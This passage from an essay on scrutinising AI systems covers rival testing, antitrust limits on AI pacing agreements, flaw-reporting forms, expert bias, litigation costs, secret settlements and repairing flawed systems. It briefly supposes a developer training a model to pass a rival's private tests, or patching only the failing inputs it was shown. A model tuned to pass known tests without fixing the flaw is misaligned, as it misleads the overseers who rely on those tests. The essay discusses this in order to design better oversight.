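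A rival that tests a model may learn how to copy it. Ehsan points to distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. A tester has many of those answers, and a list of the places where the competitor's safeguards fail. The company that hosts the model could also learn the rival's private tests and train its next model to pass them.

The 2026 draft addressed both dangers by forbidding either side to keep the other's data. Depending on how the contract defined data, that could also have stopped a tester from keeping the transcripts that proved a flaw. The review rooms and protective orders that courts use would also work poorly here, because they often exclude experts who work for competitors. A rival could separate its testers from the staff who build its models, but the best testers often do both jobs.

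A neutral body, such as a government institute, could hold the secrets instead. It would run tests written by the rival and share only enough of the output for the rival to document each failure. OpenAI wrote after the 2025 exchange that such institutes could help standardize these tests. But a tester working through an intermediary cannot easily follow up a suspicious answer with another question.

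A rival may also exaggerate. American law lets companies sue competitors over false statements in advertising, but a true result from a carefully chosen scenario is harder to challenge in court. It would help more if the rival published every transcript and the number of scenarios it tried, because the accused developer could then repeat the test and show how unusual the result was.

### Silence and competition law

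Rivals may also prefer not to expose each other's flaws. Suppose that doing so would bring a laboratory $5 million in new business, but has a 40% chance of provoking a report on its own models that would cost it $15 million. The expected loss is $6 million, so the laboratory keeps quiet even without an agreement with its rival. Similarly, in Milgrom and Roberts's model, competition reveals little when both parties want to hide the same fact.

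Rivals in other industries have sometimes agreed not to challenge or outdo each other. Some makers of brand-name drugs have paid competitors to drop challenges to their patents, and in 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled in *FTC v. Actavis* that such payments can break competition law. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the cartel. Two AI companies could similarly agree to skip an embarrassing test, or to approve each other's models without looking closely.

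As Ehsan argues, compulsory rival testing would remove companies' fear of being the only one with a written warning on file. But it would also add a cost that large companies can bear more easily than small ones, and two dominant laboratories certifying each other could keep newcomers out without making anyone safer.

Competition law may also deter honest cooperation. In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. The complaint relies on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that coordinating the pace of development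 would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said his company would not wait for one.

The suit is about pace. An agreement to test models and publish the results is much easier to defend because it gives customers more information. The legal risk grows if a company must delay a release after a bad result, since competitors would then have power over each other's launches.

Few outsiders support an antitrust exemption for the companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, and one pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Several preferred guidance from the agencies, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells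 companies whether it currently expects to challenge a proposed plan. Two laboratories could request a letter before exchanging tests, setting out which staff would take part, what they would share and when they would publish.

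## How disputed findings are judged and what partisanship costs

A challenger who finds a flaw still has to get the right people to look at it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about the existing options. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, yet most asked only for the model's name and left out details developers need, such as its version and whether the person used it through another company's product.

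Longpre and colleagues built a reporting form, also called FLARE-AI, with six required fields and up to 30 in all. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already harmed anyone, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess. Their answers determine the later questions. They can then download the report or send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. This could help when one flaw affects several companies' models, because Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish reports or share them with competitors.

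Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. The 49 experts who advised on it came from developers, universities, security bodies and similar organizations, so it may suit a security researcher better than a patient or a rejected job applicant. If the form makes reporting easier, it could also attract more worthless reports like those that flooded curl.

The developer next tries to reproduce the flaw, which is harder when a model answers the same question differently each time. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one run out of 50. A developer who repeats the question 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. "We could not reproduce it" therefore means little unless the developer states how many times it tried and on which version. Challengers should likewise report how many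 attempts they made before the failure appeared.

### How developers respond

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against automated systems. In several, the system's owner first denied the problem and later backed down. For example, a woman posted on Instagram that Tessa, a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association, had given her harmful advice. A vice president of the association publicly accused her of lying, then deleted the comment and retracted it after other users objected.

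Companies' private replies to complaints can be friendlier than public ones but achieve less. Colin Madland's post about Zoom, which led to the dispute over Twitter's cropping, also got him a call with Zoom's chief diversity officer. The call convinced him that the company was serious about fixing its virtual backgrounds, which worked worse for people with darker skin, but the public did not learn what Zoom had promised. Johnson and colleagues found that complaints handled in private were less likely to get a system fixed or discontinued. Privacy may not be the cause, however, because companies may be more willing to handle a complaint privately when they do not intend to do much about it.

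### False alarms and missed flaws

If the two sides still disagree, the fact-finder may accept a false alarm or dismiss a real flaw, so a process that produces more reports can lead to fewer correct rulings.

Suppose that 40 of 200 AI systems have a serious flaw. A neutral auditor reports 20 of the real flaws and raises 10 false alarms. Challengers, who gain from each success, report 30 of the real flaws and raise 60 false alarms. A careful fact-finder upholds 90% of the real flaws reported and 10% of the false alarms. An overstretched fact-finder, facing many technical claims from skilled advocates, upholds 80% of the real flaws reported and 30% of the false alarms.

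| | Auditor, careful fact-finder | Challengers, careful fact-finder | Challengers, overstretched fact-finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Real flaws upheld | 18 | 27 | 24 |
| False alarms upheld | 1 | 6 | 18 |
| Real flaws missed | 22 | 13 | 16 |
| Correct verdicts out of 200 | 177 | 181 | 166 |

The challengers' reports lead to more correct verdicts than the auditor's when the fact-finder is careful, but to fewer when the fact-finder is overstretched, even though they still expose more real flaws. However, missing a flaw and condemning a sound system rarely do equal harm. If missing a flaw is at least three times as bad, the challengers' reports are worth having even with an overstretched fact-finder.

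The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose the fact-finder cannot tell which of the challengers' 90 reports are real. If the challengers have the burden of proof, all 90 reports fail and none of the 40 flaws is corrected. If the developers have it, all 90 succeed, which corrects 30 of the 40 flaws but condemns 60 sound systems. Putting the burden on developers is then better only if a missed flaw is more than twice as bad as a false alarm.

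This consideration can conflict with Shin's, which favors putting the burden on the better-informed side. A hospital may know far more than its patients about a program that detects sepsis, but patients could die if a sound program were withdrawn. A fact-finder can sometimes avoid the choice with a temporary remedy. For example, a judge could restore a disabled person's hours of home care while experts test the program that cut them. If the program turns out to be right, the state will have lost some money, but leaving a wrongful cut in place could damage the person's health.

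### Experts who lean toward their side

Fact-finders often rely on experts to tell them which claims are real, and the experts may be biased without knowing it. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* by paying 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same sex offenders' files. Half believed they were working for the prosecution and half for the defense.

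Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how the experts were deceived. They had trained on two standard tests, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) and the Static-99, which estimates the risk of another offense. Some weeks later, each met for about 15 minutes with the same retired lawyer, who claimed to represent one side or the other and gave a short talk slanted toward that side. Only four experts guessed that the job was not real.

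On the PCL-R, prosecution experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than defense experts did. Scores run from 0 to 40, and 30 is the usual threshold for psychopathy. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defense expert, as a trial might. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large, in that direction, in fewer than 3% of pairs. The Static-99 leaves less to the expert's judgment and showed a smaller effect, but equivalent gaps still appeared in 18% to 20% of pairs.

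The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that not every expert's scores showed bias. When the researchers later sent participants their results, the participants tended to think other kinds of experts were more vulnerable to bias. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. Money may partly explain the bias, since the lawyer hinted at more paid work, as the association's *Predicting Sexual Crime* notes.

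In real cases the gap is larger. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* gives average PCL-R scores of about 24 from prosecution experts and 18 from defense experts who scored the same people. Some of the extra difference probably arises before scoring, because lawyers choose experts who seem sympathetic and experts choose their clients. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases and found that 140 would work for either side or the court. None would refuse only the defense, but 18 would refuse only the prosecution, and those 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 did.

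In disputes about AI, deciding whether a chatbot's answer is "harmful" requires judgment, as scoring the PCL-R does, while counting wrong face matches leaves less room for opinion. If a 15-minute talk and $400 can shift an expert's scores, months of work alongside a developer might sway an auditor too, so the risk of partisanship is not limited to challengers.

### Remedies for biased experts

Asking experts to consider the other side does not seem to reduce their bias much. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and told each of them that the defense, the prosecution side or the court had hired them. Half filled in a table comparing each piece of evidence with each possible explanation. The hiring party did not significantly change how credible participants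 found the child's statement, but those working for the defense emphasized evidence against it more than those on the prosecution side did. The table made no significant difference. Most participants were still students, so practicing experts might behave differently, but the paper also describes earlier experiments in which asking people to weigh both sides did not remove the bias.

Hiding from experts which side they are working for is more promising, and it is easier when they evaluate AI than when they evaluate offenders. A court could mix the disputed chatbot's answers with answers from other models and have experts grade them without knowing which party submitted which. This would not work for an expert who has to design the tests, because that person needs to know what the dispute is about.

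Neutral experts avoid the pressure to favor a client. The Land and Environment Court in New South Wales, Australia, uses experts whom the parties share or the court appoints, according to Pepper, one of its judges. In *When experts disagreed, who was correct?*, Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012) had two independent raters rescore 44 offenders on whom opposing experts had disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the raters' agreement was 0.95 with each other, 0.29 with the state's experts and 0.14 with the defense's.

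But the neutral raters also scored the offenders higher than the experts had, so a judge who averaged the two sides' scores would not have arrived at the neutral score. The neutral raters' agreement also does not prove that they were right. They worked only from files, while experts may also interview the offender, and two people with the same training and files can make the same mistake. In a dispute about AI, a single court-appointed expert who trusts a flawed benchmark could mislead the court with nobody present to object.

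A court can instead make the opposing experts deal with each other directly. In England, judges often ask them to write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree. In *When the joint statement is no more than really two statements*, Rix (2024) recalls meetings at which the other side's experts would not discuss the issues and only sent text to insert in the statement. Judges in England and Australia also sometimes question opposing experts together, a practice known as "hot-tubbing." The Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016) quotes a family court judge who put the same questions to three experts, one topic at a time, and encouraged them to comment on each other's answers, which took four hours when the evidence might otherwise have taken two days.

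The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Concurrent Expert Evidence* (2016) reports the view that hot-tubbing stops experts from "getting away with" flawed evidence, since someone who understands the subject can object at once. That would be valuable when a non-specialist judge hears evidence about a neural network. In a 1999 survey cited in the Federal Court of Australia's *Using the "Hot Tub"*, 35% of the Australian judges surveyed called bias the most serious problem with expert evidence, and another 35% named the way lawyers presented or tested it. Hot-tubbing responds to both complaints. But saving time does not guarantee the right answer, and a confident expert may out-talk a better one. The Civil Justice Council does not recommend the practice for every case.

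Even experts who agree on a score can present it differently. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, surveyed 109 experts and found that how they reported Static-99R results depended on which side they usually worked for. Two AI experts could likewise agree that a program is wrong 3% of the time but compare it with different rival programs. A judge can reduce this bias by setting the comparison and the pass mark before anyone sees the results.

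Rules fixed too early would stop a challenger from following up a surprising answer. It would be better to let the challenger explore freely and then confirm any finding on new inputs under fixed rules. Suppose a challenger tries 200 kinds of input on a system with no real flaws, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly looking like a failure, so about 10 will. If the expert retests those 10 on new inputs with the same 5% risk, the expected number of false alarms falls to 0.5. But the second round will miss some real flaws if it uses too few inputs.

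### When one side has more money

None of these remedies helps a challenger who cannot afford an expert. *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* (Parisi, 2002) models a lawsuit as a contest in which each side's share of the award equals its share of the total effort. If both sides have equal costs and the court relies only on their evidence, each spends a quarter of the amount in dispute, so together they spend half. With *N* rivals competing for the same award, total spending rises to (*N* − 1)/*N* of the award, or three-quarters with four rivals. Giving more weight to evidence that the court gathers itself reduces this spending, as it did in the laboratory games.

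Parisi's formula can also be applied to a challenger with little money. Suppose a dispute is worth 100 and the challenger can spend only 4. The developer's best response is to spend 16, so the challenger gets 4/20 of the award. The table compares this with two other arrangements. In the last row, half of the award depends on the court's own investigation, which finds entirely for the challenger.

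| | Challenger spends | Developer spends | Challenger's award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides can afford to compete | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Challenger can spend only 4 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Challenger can spend only 4, court also investigates | 4 | About 10 | About 64 |

If the court investigated and wrongly found for the developer, the challenger's award would fall to about 14. How much the court's investigation helps therefore depends on its competence. Parisi concludes that courts should investigate more when they are good at it and rely more on the parties when the evidence is too specialized for them, as it often will be with AI. In the model, the best arrangement usually combines the two procedures.

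Demougin and Deffains find that adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower cost to society. Inquisitorial procedure may still be better, because it lets the state decide how much to spend on an investigation instead of letting it depend on the parties' wealth.

Public funding for challengers is meant to remove this inequality while keeping the advantages of adversarial procedure. In the example above, a grant of 21 would let the poor challenger compete equally and raise the expected award from 20 to 50. It would also raise the two sides' total spending from 20 to 50, because the developer would spend more in response. A grant is therefore easiest to justify when the result will help many people besides the challenger.

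Scrutiny by affected parties can be expensive. In Idaho, an automated system cut people's home care benefits. Their lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time before reaching a settlement, according to Johnson and colleagues. A permanent public office could reuse its tests and experts from one case to the next. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home care nurses to estimate how a proposed system would affect 1,200 patients before the state used it.

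Governments often operate the systems in dispute, so the agency that runs a benefits program should not control the budget of its challengers. Paying challengers for each flaw they allege would encourage false alarms, while a fixed salary removes some of the motive that makes them useful. Public defenders are also salaried, but their duty to each client partly offsets this weakness. Public funding seems better suited to systems that affect thousands of people than to a single disputed chatbot answer, for which a court-appointed expert would cost less.

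### Settlements and secrecy

A challenger with a strong case may never get a ruling, because both sides can gain from a secret settlement. Suppose a flaw in a lending program cost each of 200 people $20,000, and only one of them has discovered it. If she wins in public, the other 199 may claim almost $4 million. The developer would do better to pay her $200,000, ten times her loss, to keep quiet. The other 199 would then get nothing and would not know about the flaw. The better the evidence of a widespread flaw, the more the developer should be willing to pay to hide it.

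Court orders can have the same effect without a settlement. The protective order on New York's DNA program kept other defendants from using what Nathaniel Adams had found. In 2019, Reuters examined 115 of the largest groups of defective-product lawsuits in American federal courts, spanning about 20 years, and found that judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health and safety in roughly half.

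A court could keep the source code and the settlement amount confidential while requiring the parties to publish the kind of flaw, the affected versions and the dates of use. A report in FLARE-AI's machine-readable format could carry this information to incident databases and to developers of similar systems. Developers would have less reason to settle early, and a few claimants would get smaller offers or wait longer for their money. These drawbacks seem acceptable when the flaw affects other people, but not when the error is confined to one person's file.

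### Repair and abandonment

After a finding, the developer still has to fix the flaw. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) recommend that organizations track each problem, rank it by risk, fix it, and check that the fix has not caused a new one. Without this follow-up, they argue, red teaming is only a performance. A challenger can help test the fix by withholding some failing inputs. If the developer repairs all 50 failures it was shown, but 40 of the 50 withheld inputs still fail, it has probably patched only the examples it saw without fixing the underlying flaw.

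Repairing a system sometimes means rebuilding it. After outside researchers found flaws in a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, its maker, Epic, replaced it with a version that used different data and recommended training it on each hospital's own patients. Some critics object to a system's purpose, as with police surveillance, and greater accuracy would not satisfy them.

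Of the 40 systems in Johnson and colleagues' study, organizations had abandoned 24 in at least one place. The researchers chose well-documented cases, so this share is not a success rate. Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems, often after publicity. Within weeks of a critical Associated Press story, Oregon's human services department decided to drop a tool for screening child welfare reports. Cases that courts or regulators decided took much longer, often years.

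Owners abandoned consumer products faster than they abandoned systems that organizations used to judge people. Chatbot users can see the answers and complain, while someone a program has flagged to the police may not know the program exists. Stand-alone products were also easier to drop than programs that other work depended on. When courts struck down systems for allocating care, officials had to find another way to assess everyone. If agencies were required to have a backup plan, a judge could more easily order them to stop using a flawed system.

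Abandoning a system often does little for people it has already harmed. In most cases where an owner dropped a system after using it, Johnson and colleagues found no review of its past decisions. For example, employers did not reconsider rejected applicants. But British exam boards withdrew grades that an algorithm had adjusted and replaced them with teachers' assessments, and the Dutch government paid 30,000 euros to each family falsely accused of benefits fraud because of an algorithm. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care it had cut, while hundreds of others received no compensation.

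Other customers may also keep using the flawed product. Some cities stopped using PredPol, a program that predicted where crimes would occur, while dozens of others still had contracts with its developer. A month after the Los Angeles police dropped the program, the company changed its name to Geolitica. A ruling against one user should therefore lead to a notice to the developer's other customers, so they can check their own past decisions and tell the people affected.

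### Combining an audit with a right of challenge

One way to combine the two approaches is to have a neutral auditor examine a system first and then let affected parties challenge the result, much as competitors can challenge a patent after an examiner approves it. The audit removes the obvious flaws at modest cost, which leaves the fact-finder with fewer disputes. If the auditor also publishes a list of the inputs it did not test, challengers will know where to look first.

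In the earlier example of 200 systems, the audit alone left 23 wrong verdicts and challengers alone left 19, both with a careful fact-finder. Suppose challengers now examine the systems after the audit, and report 10 of the 22 remaining flaws and 20 false alarms. A careful fact-finder upholds nine of the flaws and two of the false alarms, which reduces the wrong verdicts to 16. But if the audit's approval makes the fact-finder too trusting of the systems, and it upholds only five of the 10 flaws, 20 wrong verdicts remain, one more than with challengers alone. The body that hears the challenge should therefore be separate from the auditor and should not presume that the audit was right.

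In another design, affected people report a suspicion and a regulator with legal powers investigates it. This suits a rejected job applicant, who can't pay for an expert and may have only a vague idea of what went wrong. It works badly if the regulator is understaffed or does not want to embarrass another government department, so the applicant should be able to go to court if the regulator does nothing within a set time.

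In a third design, a neutral expert runs tests written by both sides on the same version of the system. The challenger's motive then influences what gets tested, but neither side controls the results. The challenger has to know enough to write useful tests and must be able to request more after seeing the first results. This design fits a dispute over one known system, such as a DNA program in a criminal trial. When millions of people use a model in ways nobody can list in advance, an audit followed by an open right of challenge would cover more of those uses.
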